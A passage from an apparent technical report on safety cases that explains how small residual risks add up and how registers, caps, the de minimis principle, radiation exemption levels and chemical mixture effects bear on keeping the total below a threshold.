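A house with a 1% chance of flooding each year has about a 26% chance of flooding at least once in 30 years. In a more recent study, *Understanding Cumulative Risk Perception from Judgments and Choices* (2019), Cristóbal De La Maza and colleagues asked people to judge flood risks over long periods and make choices about insurance. One group severely underestimated the cumulative risk and the other moderately overestimated it, so an average would have described neither group well. Those who underestimated it made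 riskier insurance choices. Giving people the cumulative figure improved their judgements and their choices.

In *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (2020), Shereen Chaudhry, Michael Hand and Howard Kunreuther examined whether this benefit lasts. Across six experiments with real money at stake, cumulative figures kept people more willing to protect themselves, even when they made repeated decisions and saw the results. This matters for safety assessors because they also make many similar decisions and nearly always see that nothing went wrong.

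These studies mostly involved students and members of the public, who had to judge the totals for themselves. A safety assessor can easily add up a list of numbers, so the results are weak evidence about registers that contain numerical estimates. They are more relevant when the entries are ratings from a matrix, or when an assessor approves doubts one at a time over several months, because the assessor then has little more help in judging the total than the participants had.

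*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) provides some direct evidence that expertise does not protect people from a misleading layout. Participants saw a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start, and some versions left out whole branches. Experienced car mechanics, like students, were not sensitive enough to what was missing. Participants also judged a cause to be more important when it was split into two branches. Splitting a risk can therefore raise people's estimate of it, even while making each entry more likely to pass.

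### Checks on a register

An assessor can test whether a verdict depends on how people wrote the list. DE&S recommends something similar for safety arguments in general, after a review that followed a fatal accident found weaknesses in how its teams managed safety. It considers it good practice to analyse selected parts afresh and see whether the conclusions are the same. For a register, the checks are:

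1. Merge entries that share a cause, and estimate the merged doubt from its own worst result without looking at the old figures. If the new estimate is higher than the sum of the entries, the original list may have left out a combination of failures, as the list of wheel studs did. If it is lower, two entries may describe the same risk.
2. Split the register again along different lines, for example by component instead of by the tool that found the problem. A group that passes under one arrangement and fails under another needs attention even if the developers prefer the first arrangement.
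3. Add up everything, including the doubts that people called negligible. If the entries have only ratings, add the lowest values that the ratings allow and then the highest. When the threshold lies between the two totals, the ratings cannot settle the matter and the developers need better estimates.
4. Compare the verdicts. If they differ, the assessor should find out which estimate or omission is responsible before anyone accepts the register.

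The most important check is to add up all the risks, because regrouping alone cannot change the total. If the estimates are right and the total is below the threshold, every group is below it too. But the sum omits any risk that the entries leave out, so the assessor also needs to merge entries and estimate them again.

Suppose a register has 16 doubts, each worth 5 in a million per year, in four groups of four. The total is 80 in a million, below the threshold of 100 in a million. The assessor then notices that one doubt in each group depends on the same technician having calibrated the instruments correctly. Those four entries add up to 20 in a million, but a bad calibration would disable several safeguards at once, and a new estimate of that risk is 50 in a million. Replacing the four entries with this estimate raises the total to 110 in a million, above the threshold.

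## Keeping a group of minor risks below the threshold

Bloomfield and Rushby leave it to developers to work out how to keep a group of minor risks below the threshold. Most of the steps follow from the definitions, with the static analyser's warnings as the example:

1. Name the group and the source its members share, for instance "warnings that the analyser could not settle and that engineers dismissed after reading the code". Anyone can then tell whether a new doubt belongs to it.
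2. Estimate the risk of one typical member, which is 5 in a million per year for a warning. Members that are much worse than the rest need their own estimates.
3. Set a cap on the group's total risk and convert it into a number of members. If the warnings may use half of the threshold of 1 in 10,000 per year, the cap is 5 in 100,000, or ten warnings.
4. Assign an owner, a named person with the authority to have warnings removed.
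5. Count the members. If the group exceeds either cap, reduce it and estimate the remaining risk again.
6. Record the count, the estimate, the caps and the owner, with a reason for every change.

The whole threshold would allow 19 warnings, but the cap is ten to leave room for other groups in the safety case. Similarly, each failure condition in an aeroplane is allowed only a share of the regulators' target.

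The group needs a cap on its total risk as well as on the number of warnings. Anyone can check the number every week, but the limit on it is right only while the risk estimate for one warning is right. If the engineers overlook twice as many real faults as the developers assumed, ten warnings use up the entire threshold even though the count has not changed.

The Clarissa software counts the residual doubts in each class. But a single total for all minor doubts mixes the analyser's warnings with doubts about sensors and maintenance, so developers still need to tag each group and record its cap. Developers can also use Clarissa to colour the parts of an argument by confidence, with cut-offs they choose. This can help a reviewer see how much of the case a set of residual doubts might affect.

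### Why ten warnings pass and a hundred fail

The risk from the warnings is the product of four quantities:

risk per year = number of warnings × share that are real faults × chance that a reviewer dismisses a real fault × chance per year that the fault causes a serious accident

Suppose that 5% of the warnings are real faults, that a reviewer dismisses 10% of the real ones, and that each missed fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a serious accident. These invented figures break the risk down differently from the earlier ones, but they also give 5 in a million per warning, so the totals for ten and a hundred warnings are the same.

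The developers can check such figures against what the reviewers found. With these percentages, a review of a hundred warnings should turn up four or five real faults. The engineers in the example found none, which would have only about a 1% chance of happening if the percentages were right and the warnings independent. So at least one percentage is probably wrong, but the result does not show which. If only 0.5% of the warnings are real faults, the group's total risk is 5 in 100,000 per year, which meets its cap. If 5% are real and the engineers dismiss nearly all of them, the total is almost 5 in 1,000 per year, or nearly fifty times the threshold.

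One way to find out is to plant known faults that set off the same kind of warning and count how many the engineers catch. Planted faults may be easier to recognise than real ones, so the result could overstate how many real faults the engineers would catch, but it would be better than no measurement.

In the worst case, where every warning is a real fault and every review was wrong, the hundred warnings would add up to a risk of about 1 in 10 per year with these figures, 200 times the ordinary estimate. Capping the number of warnings could not help, because each one would be significant on its own.

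### Testing the remedies

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using a better tool or a different method. The better tool might be a theorem prover, which tries to prove mathematically that the code cannot fail in a particular way. The developers could also add a second reviewer. The table applies the formula to different versions of these remedies, with the chance of an accident still 1 in 1,000.

| Remedy | Warnings | Share real | Chance of dismissal | Risk per year | Within the cap? |
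|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 5% | 10% | 5 in 10,000 | no |
| Prover settles 90 typical warnings | 10 | 5% | 10% | 5 in 100,000 | yes |
| Prover clears 90 false alarms | 10 | 50% | 10% | 5 in 10,000 | no |
| Second, independent reviewer | 100 | 5% | 1% | 5 in 100,000 | yes |
| Second reviewer misses half of what the first missed | 100 | 5% | 5% | 2.5 in 10,000 | no |

The better prover leaves only ten of the hundred warnings, but no sound prover can prove that a real fault is absent. If five of the hundred warnings are real and the prover only clears false alarms, all five are among the ten that remain. The machine is then exactly as dangerous as before, even though the register is a tenth as long. To bring this group within its cap, the reviewers would have to dismiss no more than 1% of the real faults. They might come closer to that than before, since they would have ten times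 as long for each warning.

The remedy works as intended if the tool can also confirm real faults, for instance by producing an input that makes the program fail, so that the developers can repair them. Either way, the developers need a new estimate for the remaining warnings, because the old one described a typical warning in the original group.

With two reviewers, a real fault stays in the machine only if both dismiss it. If each misses 10% of faults and their mistakes are independent, 1% get past both, and the group of risks meets its cap. But two engineers who learned the language from the same course may well overlook the same faults. If the second misses half of what the first missed, 5% get past both, and the group of risks is still at two and a half times the threshold.

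The reviewers' individual records would not show whether they tend to miss the same faults, because each could miss 10% of all real faults either way. The developers have to look at the faults that the first reviewer missed and count how many the second caught. To bring the group below even the full threshold, the second reviewer must miss fewer than a fifth of those. Showing this with 95% confidence would take at least 14 such faults, with the second reviewer catching every one. Since the first reviewer misses one fault in ten, the developers would have to plant about 140. A different method, such as running tests aimed at the code behind each warning, may be safer than a second reviewer, because it is less likely to fail for the same reasons.

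A link between risks can change a system's total risk and also whether it looks safer than another. Barker and colleagues considered ten illustrative risks for a ship with a crew and ten for one without. When they treated the risks as independent, the crewed ship had the lower upper estimate. When they instead assumed that one of the crewed ship's risks made another more likely, that ship's upper estimate rose about sixfold, well above the other's. Experts can spot an obvious link, such as a power failure that shuts down several systems, but Barker and colleagues warn that they may miss the effects of reduced staffing or deferred maintenance. A staffing cut could likewise leave both reviewers of the warnings with too little time.

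### Who owns the group

Railways have detailed rules about who is responsible for a risk, because several companies usually share one system. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) sets out how these companies must assess significant changes. The company that proposes a change keeps a record of all identified hazards, and each entry names the organisation that has to manage the hazard. A company that cannot carry out a safety measure can pass the hazard to another organisation only if that organisation agrees. The proposer also may not assign an organisation a safety requirement outside that organisation's control.

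The European Railway Agency's *Guide for the application of the CSM Regulation* (2022), which covers an earlier version of the regulation, explains that dividing work among companies can itself create residual risks where their responsibilities meet. Each company directly controls the risks of its own activities, but the proposer has to decide who manages these shared risks.

The analyser's warnings could fall into such a gap. Suppose half of them concern software from a supplier. The supplier may assume that the machine's manufacturer will judge their effect on safety, while the manufacturer assumes that the supplier has read them, so each has a reason to leave them out of its count. Making the manufacturer's safety manager the owner solves only part of the problem if the contract gives the manager no right to demand changes to the supplier's code. The manager could then report that the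 group had exceeded its cap, but could not bring the group's risk back down.

Ownership also matters when an estimate turns out to be wrong. Under the railway regulation, anyone who discovers that a safety measure is inadequate must notify the proposer, who informs the company responsible for the measure. That company must then tell everyone it knows to be affected, including users of other systems that rely on the same measure. If the engineers' error rate proves higher than expected, the teams on every project that used those engineers need to know, because each project has a cap based on the old figure.

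### The railway cap on small risks

The regulation also caps the combined total of small risks. Experts may classify a risk as "broadly acceptable" if it is so small that a further safety measure would be unreasonable. The company need not analyse the hazard further, but it must still record the hazard and justify the classification so that an independent assessor can check it. When classifying risks, the experts must take into account that the broadly acceptable risks together do not exceed "a defined proportion of the overall risk". The European Commission does not specify the proportion.

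ORR, the British rail regulator, describes these risks as insignificant or negligible for all practical purposes. Its examples are a meteorite strike, which is extremely unlikely, and a paper cut, which does almost no harm. It expects companies to set aside few hazards in this way. The cap therefore covers risks that Bloomfield and Rushby would probably call negligible, and it makes companies consider the total of the risks they have stopped analysing. The rules may soon change, since the rail standards body RSSB plans to review its guidance towards the end of 2026, after an updated regulation comes out.

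A cap set as a proportion of the total risk, unlike a fixed cap, falls when the other risks are reduced and rises when they grow. Suppose a railway sets the proportion at 10%, and its broadly acceptable risks add up to 100 in a million per year while all the others add up to 900. The broadly acceptable risks are exactly at the cap. If engineers halve the other risks to 450, the broadly acceptable ones make up 18% of the total and exceed the cap, although they haven't changed and the railway is safer. If the other risks doubled to 1,800, the broadly acceptable ones could also double without exceeding the cap.

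This makes the proportion a poor limit on how dangerous the railway is allowed to be. It works better as a limit on how much of the risk is left unanalysed, which seems to be its purpose. When the large risks shrink, the small ones make up more of the remaining risk and should be examined more closely. The machine's reviewer needs a fixed cap, because they have to decide whether the total risk is below 1 in 10,000 per year.

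When companies estimate risks explicitly, the regulation lets them judge acceptability for each hazard separately or for all the hazards in the estimate combined, depending on the criteria they use. A company that judges each hazard separately could accept many individually tolerable risks without adding them up.

### A separate judgement of the total

Makers of medical devices have to judge the total residual risk as well as each individual risk. Under ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management, a manufacturer first decides whether each residual risk is acceptable. After putting all the safety measures in place, it considers all the residual risks together and weighs this overall risk against the device's benefits. The manufacturer must set out its method and criteria for this in its risk management plan. If the overall risk is unacceptable, the manufacturer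 can add safety measures or change the device or its intended use. The EU's AI Act has a similar overall test for high-risk AI systems.

This would stop a manufacturer from approving five groups just because each is below its own limit. But the standard has no common figure for the total, and manufacturers may judge the total without adding any numbers. Because they compare the total with the device's benefits, the same total might be acceptable for a heart pump and unacceptable for a thermometer. A safety case with a fixed threshold leaves less room for such judgements, if whoever set the threshold had already considered the benefits.

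ASEMS Online's *Risk Acceptance* (2022), guidance from the British Ministry of Defence, similarly requires managers to review every individual risk and the system's aggregated risk before they finalise the safety case report. They must ask whether they have done all that is reasonably practicable to reduce the risk from accidents "individually and in total". However, the main output of the procedure is management's endorsement of the evidence for each accident in the hazard log. A project could produce all those endorsements without stating the total risk in any document, so it would be sensible to add an entry for the total, with its own figure and signature.

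The ministry recommends accepting risks as engineers resolve each hazard, which avoids a rush at the end. For a group of minor risks, this works only if every acceptance updates the group's count. Otherwise, a manager who approves two warnings a week will have approved a hundred within a year without ever considering more than two at a time.

### Adding up impaired safeguards offshore

On oil and gas installations, the number of small risks changes from day to day as equipment degrades, maintenance falls behind and staff override safety devices. Operators usually assess each impaired safeguard on its own and introduce a temporary measure. *Evaluation, Visualization and Monitoring of Cumulative Risk Exposure* (Olusanya, Adeyemi and Olusanya, 2021) reports that HSE has advised operators to consider these assessments in combination, and that the industry body Oil and Gas UK published guidance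 on doing so in 2016. Under that guidance, operators list the impairments, filter them if there are too many, group them, look for interactions, and then decide together whether the cumulative risk is acceptable.

Olusanya and colleagues, who are consultants, describe their own software for this task. It uses diagrams of the paths by which an accident could develop and the safeguards along each path. Every safeguard gets a score between 0 and 1 for its condition and a weight between 0 and 1 for its type, with the highest weight for safeguards that prevent an accident from starting. The software multiplies the two numbers and adds the results along each path. It then calculates how much protection the path has lost:

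lost protection = (ideal protection − actual protection) ÷ ideal protection

If the loss is 40% or more, the consultants advise the operator to restore the failing safeguard or at least add another measure. The path with the greatest loss represents the whole hazard.

The scoring accounts for redundant parts. A pressure trip that needs two of its three sensors can still work after one fails, though in worse condition. If a second fails, the software treats the trip as impaired. The scoring also covers human safeguards, such as crane operator training, which staff assess by answering survey questions.

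The consultants applied the method to three past accidents. In two, the loss exceeded 40% on every path, and in the third it reached 56% on one path. They conclude that the software would have given an early warning. This is weak evidence, because they scored the safeguards from investigation reports that already described what had failed. They also don't report how often installations without accidents would have exceeded 40%, so an operator cannot tell how many of the software's warnings would be false alarms.

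The percentage can also make a large increase in risk look small. Suppose a path has five equally weighted safeguards, and each independently fails 1 time in 10, so all five fail together 1 time in 100,000. If one is out of service, the path has lost 20% of its protection by this method, which is well below the limit, but the chance that nothing stops the accident has risen tenfold. With two out of service, the loss is 40% and the chance is 100 times what it was with all five working.

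Using the worst path to represent the hazard also hides how many paths have deteriorated. Ten paths that have each lost 39% get the same figure as one path that has lost 39% and nine that are intact. The operator can see how badly the safeguards on the worst path have deteriorated, but not how the risks from several paths add up. The method may help an operator decide what to repair first, but to check a threshold, the operator would still have to estimate how often each path leads to an accident and add the results.

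### Risk budgets for AI components

In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) propose dividing an AI system's risk among its datasets, hardware and models, and giving each a budget. Their software would continually estimate the three risks from the system's behaviour while it is in use. If one exceeded its budget, the software could restrict the data, computing power or model that the system uses.

Banerjee and Raju stress that the division is only approximate. The components interact, and some risk comes from elsewhere, such as the people who oversee the system or the external tools it uses, so the three parts may add up to less than the real total. They warn that keeping a system within its three budgets guarantees that it is within the overall limit only if the overall budget also covers this error.

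For a threshold of 100 in a million per year, developers might allow 40 for the model, 30 for the data and 20 for the hardware, and reserve 10 for error. Suppose the estimates are 38, 29 and 19, which add up to 86, and interactions add another 12 that nobody has assigned to a component. The real total is 98, just below the threshold. If the developers had allocated all 100 to the components and the components had used it all, the same interactions would have raised the total to 112.

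In any safety case, the same kind of reserve could cover combinations of faults from different groups, which neither group's estimate may include.

Banerjee and Raju also warn that unused budget in one component can offset an excess in another, so that the total doesn't reveal it. If the model's risk is 55, the data's 15 and the hardware's 10, the sum is only 80, although the model is far above its budget of 40. They would require corrective action here. A safety case could still pass on its total, but the data's owner could later use the rest of the data budget in good faith and push the total over the limit. The owners should therefore agree on any transfer of budget and change both caps when they do.

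The main difficulty is that nobody can observe the component risks directly. Banerjee and Raju prove that their system would stay within its budgets if certain assumptions hold, including that its estimates of the chance of exceeding a budget are well calibrated. Developers would have to show that such estimates are well calibrated for serious accidents that have never happened. They would also have to decide how to measure harm and how large the budgets should be.

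### Caps that follow the count

A cap loses its value if developers raise it whenever a group exceeds it. Suppose there are 25 warnings and the cap is 10. The developers could remove 15 warnings, or they could decide that their reviewers dismiss only 4% of real faults instead of 10%, which lowers the total risk for 25 warnings to exactly 5 in 100,000 per year, and then raise the cap to 25.

The new percentage may be correct, but if there had been nine warnings, probably nobody would have looked for a better figure. Developers who revise estimates only when a group fails will nearly always revise them downwards. They can guard against this by deciding in advance what evidence can change an estimate, such as a trial with planted faults every six months, and using the result whether it raises or lowers the estimate.

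The owner of a group should not also set its cap. Barker and colleagues argue that the accountable decision-maker has to set the rules for adding up risks, because assessors working on one part of a ship have no authority over the methods other projects use. A shortage of money is not a good reason to raise a cap, since the Ministry of Defence's guidance rules out project budget limits as a justification for accepting a risk as low as reasonably practicable.

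Sometimes a group needs a higher cap. If the developers cannot get the analyser's warnings below 15, the decision-maker can raise the cap by 25 in a million per year, provided they take the same amount from another part of the threshold. In a safety case that gives half of the threshold to the software and a quarter to the sensors, this would use up everything set aside for doubts discovered later.

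## When a risk may be called negligible and left alone

Once developers call a group of doubts negligible, they can stop counting it, so a mistake here is harder to notice than a mistake about minor risks, which their owner still counts. The usual reason for giving a risk no further attention is the de minimis principle, under which people may disregard a risk below some level. The name comes from a Latin maxim meaning that the law does not concern itself with trifles.

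### Three versions of the principle

Defenders of the de minimis principle disagree about what has to be small for a risk to be left alone. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, attribute one version to Martin Peterson, who looks only at the probability of the harm. In Joseph Fiksel's version, the expected harm (probability multiplied by severity) has to be small. Regulators also use a cost-based version, leaving a risk alone if treating it would cost more than the treatment is worth.

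These versions can lead to different decisions. Someone who ignores every probability below 1 in a million would ignore a 1 in 100 million chance per year of a catastrophe a thousand times as bad as the reviewer's serious accident. But measured by expected harm, ten such risks would together reach the reviewer's threshold.

Regulators can leave much larger risks alone when they judge by whether control is worthwhile instead of by the size of the risk. IAEA's *Application of the Concept of Exemption* (2023) allows them to exempt a radioactive source either because its risk is low or because control would bring no net benefit. They can exempt large quantities of naturally radioactive material that give a dose of about 1 millisievert a year, a hundred times the level for artificial sources. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) explains in a consultation draft that controlling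 much smaller doses from such material would be impracticable, because natural radiation varies from place to place by far more than those doses.

Bloomfield and Rushby's negligible class applies a version of the expected-harm principle to all doubts of one kind together. A doubt that is merely expensive to repair does not belong in this class. Developers may have good reasons to leave it unrepaired, but they still have to count its risk.

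Lundgren and Stefánsson also distinguish ignoring a risk from accepting it. A patient may accept a high risk of side effects because a medicine is likely to help, but someone who ignores a risk leaves it out of the decision. Assessors should accept negligible doubts rather than ignore them, since Bloomfield and Rushby require them to consider the risk first. A negligible risk is also still greater than zero. ICRP wants people to stop using the phrase "de minimis dose" because it has been misread as a dose with no risk. A manager who makes the same mistake about a negligible group of risks will leave it out of the total.

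### The argument from accumulation

The main objection to the principle is that ignored risks can add up:

1. Each of many risks is below the level.
2. People may ignore any risk below the level.
3. If people may ignore each of several risks, they may ignore all of them together.
4. Together, the risks exceed the level.

If people may ignore any risk below a set level, and may ignore together any risks they may ignore separately, then they may ignore a combined risk above that level, which the level was supposed to prevent. The argument resembles the lottery paradox, with ignoring a risk in place of believing that a ticket will lose.

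Suppose a new chemical gives each of a country's 10 million people a 1 in a million chance of dying. About ten people will probably die, and at least one almost certainly will. But a town of 1,000 people has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a death. If officials assess each town separately and ignore a risk that small, they will ignore deaths across the country that are almost certain to happen.

Lundgren and Stefánsson use this kind of case to present a dilemma. If people apply the principle locally, they may ignore a death that is certain to happen. If they apply it to the whole population over time, they have to consider every other risk the population will face, including chemicals that nobody has introduced yet. No real regulator can do this, so Lundgren and Stefánsson conclude that the principle has no place in rational decision-making.

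The first and last premises describe the risks, so anyone who wants to keep using a level has to change one of the other two. The most direct way is to reject the third premise and apply the level to the sum of the risks. Being allowed to ignore one risk then no longer means being allowed to ignore all of them.

The dilemma is a serious problem for this reply when a regulator must consider a whole society, but less so when an assessor is considering one machine. The threshold already specifies whose risk counts and over what period, and the analyser can list every style warning. The assessor still has to guess how many more warnings there could be, but need not predict every other danger the operators will face.

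However, adding up the risks takes work, and the main reason to ignore small risks is to save work. Adler (2007), in *Why De Minimis?*, argues that only the limits of policymakers' reasoning could justify cutoffs below which risks are ignored, and that it is unclear which cutoffs those limits justify. Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that a cutoff saves no effort if people have to examine the total risk before applying the cutoff.

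The negligible class still saves a lot of work when there are thousands of similar warnings. The assessor can estimate the risk of a typical warning and multiply it by the largest plausible number of warnings, without studying the rest. This doesn't work for a mixed collection of doubts about sensors, software and training, which is a good reason to limit the negligible class to doubts of a similar kind.

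### A rule about where to look

Another reply is to change the second premise to say that people may leave a small risk until later without deciding that it is acceptable. Leaving a hundred small risks until later does not imply that their total is acceptable.

Mumpower (1986), in *An Analysis of the de minimis Strategy for Risk Management*, found that ignoring small risks would usually be helpful or harmless, but that the risk actually ignored could sometimes differ greatly from the nominal level. The reviewer's hundred warnings would create such a gap, because a level just high enough to ignore each warning would lead people to ignore about a hundred times that level in total. Mumpower recommended evaluating these strategies by their effect on the whole portfolio of risks. A rule for choosing which risks to examine first therefore needs a later check on all the risks set aside.

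Lundgren and Stefánsson have a separate objection to ignoring small risks completely. Suppose a committee has to choose between two playground paints, identical except that one contains a chemical that can cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. The paint without the chemical is at least as good in every case, and better if a child with the condition visits the playground. But if the committee ignores this tiny risk, it has to rank the paints as equally good.

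This objection is convincing. The committee can still use a cutoff to decide which risks to study first, but once it knows that one paint is safer, it should choose that paint. Similarly, if developers can remove thousands of style warnings without extra work or side effects, they should do so even if the warnings are negligible.

One possible repair to the de minimis principle is to ignore a small risk only when strong evidence supports the estimate. Lundgren and Stefánsson had already argued that this would not help, because the same dilemma arises at whatever strength of evidence is required for using a cutoff. Aven and Seif nevertheless defended the principle as useful in practice, and Stefánsson and Lundgren responded in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (2022). Strong evidence protects an assessor against a bad estimate, but a hundred small risks can still add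 up to an unacceptable total even if each is estimated accurately.

Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, proposes ignoring possibilities because they are abnormal rather than improbable. Roughly, an event is abnormal if it would need a special explanation. A particular lottery ticket is unlikely to win, but a win would need no special explanation, so it would not be abnormal. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023) raised three objections in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* Smith answered them in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* and suggested ways to modify the theory.

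Abnormality seems a poor test of which risks a safety case can neglect. It is normal for an engineer to misread one warning in a hundred, so a reviewer could not use this test to ignore the risk of misreading any of them. Other accidents would each need a special explanation, so the test would let the reviewer ignore each one, but if there are enough of them, their combined probability can still exceed the threshold.

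### How radiation protection chose 10 microsieverts

A third way to answer the argument is to set the threshold for a negligible risk so low that the expected number of such risks will together stay within an acceptable total. In radiation protection, for example, regulators may exempt an artificial radioactive source without further consideration if nobody is likely to receive more than about 10 microsieverts a year from it. A microsievert is a millionth of a sievert, the unit of radiation dose.

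The figure goes back to IAEA's *Principles for the Exemption of Radiation Sources and Practices from Regulatory Control* (1988). Experts at the time thought that people were generally unconcerned about an annual risk of death between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a million. They estimated that one sievert carried a 1 in 100 risk of fatal cancer, and assumed that smaller doses carried proportionally smaller risks. Dividing the risks by this factor gives the corresponding doses:

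1 in 10 million ÷ 1 in 100 per sievert = 10 microsieverts

1 in a million ÷ 1 in 100 per sievert = 100 microsieverts

A comparison with natural radiation gave a similar range. The average person received about 2,000 microsieverts a year from nature, and people seldom considered differences in natural radiation when they moved house. One to a few per cent of the natural dose, or 20 to 100 microsieverts, therefore seemed trivial. This support is weaker, since people may ignore these differences only because they don't know about them. Peterson also points out that natural risks, such as that from radon gas, can be serious.

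Linsley explains in *International Developments on the Concepts of Exclusion, Exemption and Clearance* that the experts chose about 10 microsieverts, the bottom of the range they considered trivial, because one person could be significantly exposed to several exempt sources. Someone exposed to ten sources at that level would receive 100 microsieverts, the top of the range.

ICRP describes a less orderly history. The original conclusion was that an average dose of "some tens of microsieverts" a year to the most exposed group was trivial. Later standards changed this to "of the order of 10", which people then treated as exactly 10. ICRP calls the change "a significant ratcheting down of the original judgment". Both accounts may be right, since the experts could have deliberately chosen a low figure that others later applied too strictly.

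The reason for the figure has also changed. Linsley reports that researchers later concluded that radiation was more dangerous per unit of dose than previously thought, which should have lowered the figure. It stayed the same because experts now thought it unlikely that anyone would be significantly exposed to more than one exempt source at a time. But in 2023 the IAEA still gave exposure to several sources as the reason for choosing 10.

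The same margin cannot fully cover both exposure to several sources and an underestimate of the risk per unit of dose. If that risk is five times the 1988 estimate, a source at the level carries a risk of 1 in 2 million per year. Two such sources reach 1 in a million, and ten reach 5 in a million. The level may still be safe enough, because the IAEA uses deliberately cautious exposure models to calculate how much material people may use without control. But developers who leave a margin in a threshold should record what it is for, because someone may otherwise rely on it for a second purpose.

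A limit on each person's dose does not limit the total number of deaths. If 10 million people each received 10 microsieverts a year, the 1988 risk estimate would imply about one death a year. The 1988 principles therefore added a second test, on the sum of everyone's doses. If the total was below about 1 person-sievert for each year of the practice, equal to 100,000 people receiving 10 microsieverts each, regulators could exempt the practice without comparing exemption with other options. The total in this example is 100 person-sieverts, so regulators would have to show that exemption was the best option.

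Using both tests partly answers Lundgren and Stefánsson's dilemma, because one protects individuals and the other counts harm across the population. According to ICRP, however, the test for individuals had always been stricter in practice. The rule IAEA quotes in 2023 for exemption without further consideration has only a test for individuals.

The IAEA also has rules against splitting. A facility that keeps radioactive material in several places must add up the whole amount, and it may not describe a bulk quantity as several moderate ones to get a more generous limit. But an owner with facilities on separate sites may assess each site on its own, so the rules do not cover accumulation across sites.

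### One chemical or a whole mixture

A negligible-risk level for each item works only if whoever sets it knows roughly how many items there will be. The National Academies' *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* notes that proposed levels for radiation are typically higher than those the US Food and Drug Administration considers for food additives, because people encounter far fewer sources of radiation than food additives.

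The same chapter distinguishes two ways that risks add up. One chemical may reach a person through water, air and food, but one or two of these routes usually dominate, so the total risk is unlikely to be more than several times the largest. The number of different chemicals is a bigger concern. If drinking water contained 300 chemicals, each with a cancer risk of 1 in 10 million per year, the total risk would be 3 in 100,000 per year.

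Regulators could instead set a single level for the combined risk from everything in drinking water, or everything that one factory releases. This limits the total directly, but someone has to divide it among the chemicals and leave some for new ones. A level for each chemical is easier to apply, since a company can test its product without knowing about anyone else's. Developers of a single machine need this convenience less because they can see the whole list of doubts.

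### Eight chemicals with no visible effect

Both kinds of level require an estimate of each chemical's effect, and an effect can be too small to measure without being zero. Silva, Rajapakse and Kortenkamp tested this in *Something from "nothing"* (2002). They chose eight chemicals that weakly imitate the hormone oestrogen, including bisphenol A, used in plastics, and genistein, found in soya. They measured their effects on yeast cells that respond to oestrogen.

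Toxicologists often report the highest concentration at which they found no statistically significant effect. Kortenkamp's *Endocrine Disruption* describes a study of eight chemicals in which the researchers wanted a stricter standard, so they also estimated the concentration at which each chemical would produce 1% of the maximum effect. They then mixed all eight, each at half its estimated concentration. Each chemical's own effect was too small to measure, but the mixture had a clear effect.

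The effect was also much larger than the sum of the eight expected effects. The chemicals act on the same receptor, so each behaves like an extra dose of the others. Eight chemicals, each at half the concentration that produces 1% of the maximum effect, are equivalent to one chemical at four times that concentration. Suppose, for illustration, that the effect rises with the square of the dose. Each chemical alone then produces 0.25% of the maximum, and the eight effects add up to 2%. But the combined dose produces sixteen times the 1% effect, or 16%. The researchers predicted their results very well by adding the doses and then calculating the effect.

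Trivial doubts can combine the way the late brake and the late sensor do. Before multiplying the risk of one doubt by the number of doubts, assessors should check whether many of them weaken the same safeguard.

In a related experiment, Kortenkamp's group combined eleven weak chemicals with oestradiol, a much stronger natural hormone, using 50,000 times as much of the chemicals as the hormone. Each chemical's effect alone was again too small to measure, but together they almost doubled the hormone's effect.

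A finding of "no effect" may therefore depend more on the test than on the chemical. In another laboratory test, Kortenkamp estimated that the pesticide ingredient o,p'-DDT produced about 9% of its maximum effect at its supposed "no effect" concentration. Tests that have more variable results or include fewer concentrations tend to give higher "no effect" levels, so a poor test can make a chemical look safer.

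Small effects matter even if chemicals act independently. Kortenkamp calculates that a hundred chemicals that each produce 1% of the maximum effect would together produce 63% of it, and that at 0.1% each they would produce 9.5%.

Yeast cells cannot show what would happen in a human body, which processes chemicals and regulates its own hormones. Kortenkamp agreed that scientists would have to repeat the work in animals. In a later review, *Ten Years of Mixing Cocktails*, Kortenkamp reported good evidence that adding doses predicts the combined effects of similar hormone-disrupting chemicals on various outcomes. The yeast experiment shows that a mixture is not necessarily harmless just because no single ingredient has a measurable effect, but it does not establish that everyday exposures are harmful.

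### What would move style warnings out of the class

Suppose the machine's code has 2,000 style warnings, and the developers think it could never have more than 5,000. If each carries a risk of 1 in a billion per year, their combined risk is at most 5 in a million per year. The developers have allowed the group 10 in a million, a tenth of the threshold, so calling its risk negligible seems reasonable.

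An accident-free record would not be enough to support the estimate. If similar machines had run for a total of 1,000 years without a serious accident, the developers could be 95% confident only that the risk was below about 3 in 1,000 per year, which is thirty times the threshold. They would need about 30,000 such years to show with the same confidence that the risk was below 1 in 10,000, and more to show that it was below the group's own limit.

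A better test is to correct the layout with an automatic tool and compare the compiled program (the version the machine runs) before and after. If the two are identical, the layout had no effect on what the machine does. But untidy code could still mislead the next programmer who changes it, so the developers also need to check whether layout contributed to any past faults.

Several findings should make them reconsider the group:

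- **A fault that a style problem helped to hide.** Misleading indentation, for instance, can make a line look as though it runs only under certain conditions when it always runs. The developers should then estimate the indentation warnings separately. If there are 200, each with a risk of 1 in 10 million per year, they add up to 20 in a million, twice the limit for all style warnings. A thousand would reach the whole threshold, so if that many are plausible, these warnings are minor and need a cap.
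- **Many more warnings than expected.** If the developers import old code with 50,000 style warnings, the group's risk rises to 50 in a million even though the risk of each warning is unchanged.
- **An effect on other safeguards.** Suppose untidy code makes reviewers dismiss 12% of real faults instead of 10%. The risk from ten of the analyser's more serious warnings then rises from 50 to 60 in a million per year. The style warnings have caused the extra 10 in a million, although none of them could cause an accident on its own.
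- **A change in what "style" covers.** An update to the analyser may add warnings about confusing names to the same category, or the developers may move some code to a language in which indentation changes what the program does. In either case, the old estimate no longer describes the group.

Someone has to notice these changes after the developers have stopped counting. The IAEA requires whoever holds an exemption to check periodically that its conditions still hold, and to tell the regulator if a change invalidates it. Developers could similarly record the risk estimate for one style warning, the largest number of warnings they assumed and the version of the analyser, and name someone to check these whenever the code or the tool changes.

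## Small increases over successive changes and releases

A safety case covers one system at one point in time. An organisation that approves many systems, or many versions of one system, can keep each of them below the risk threshold while their combined risk grows.

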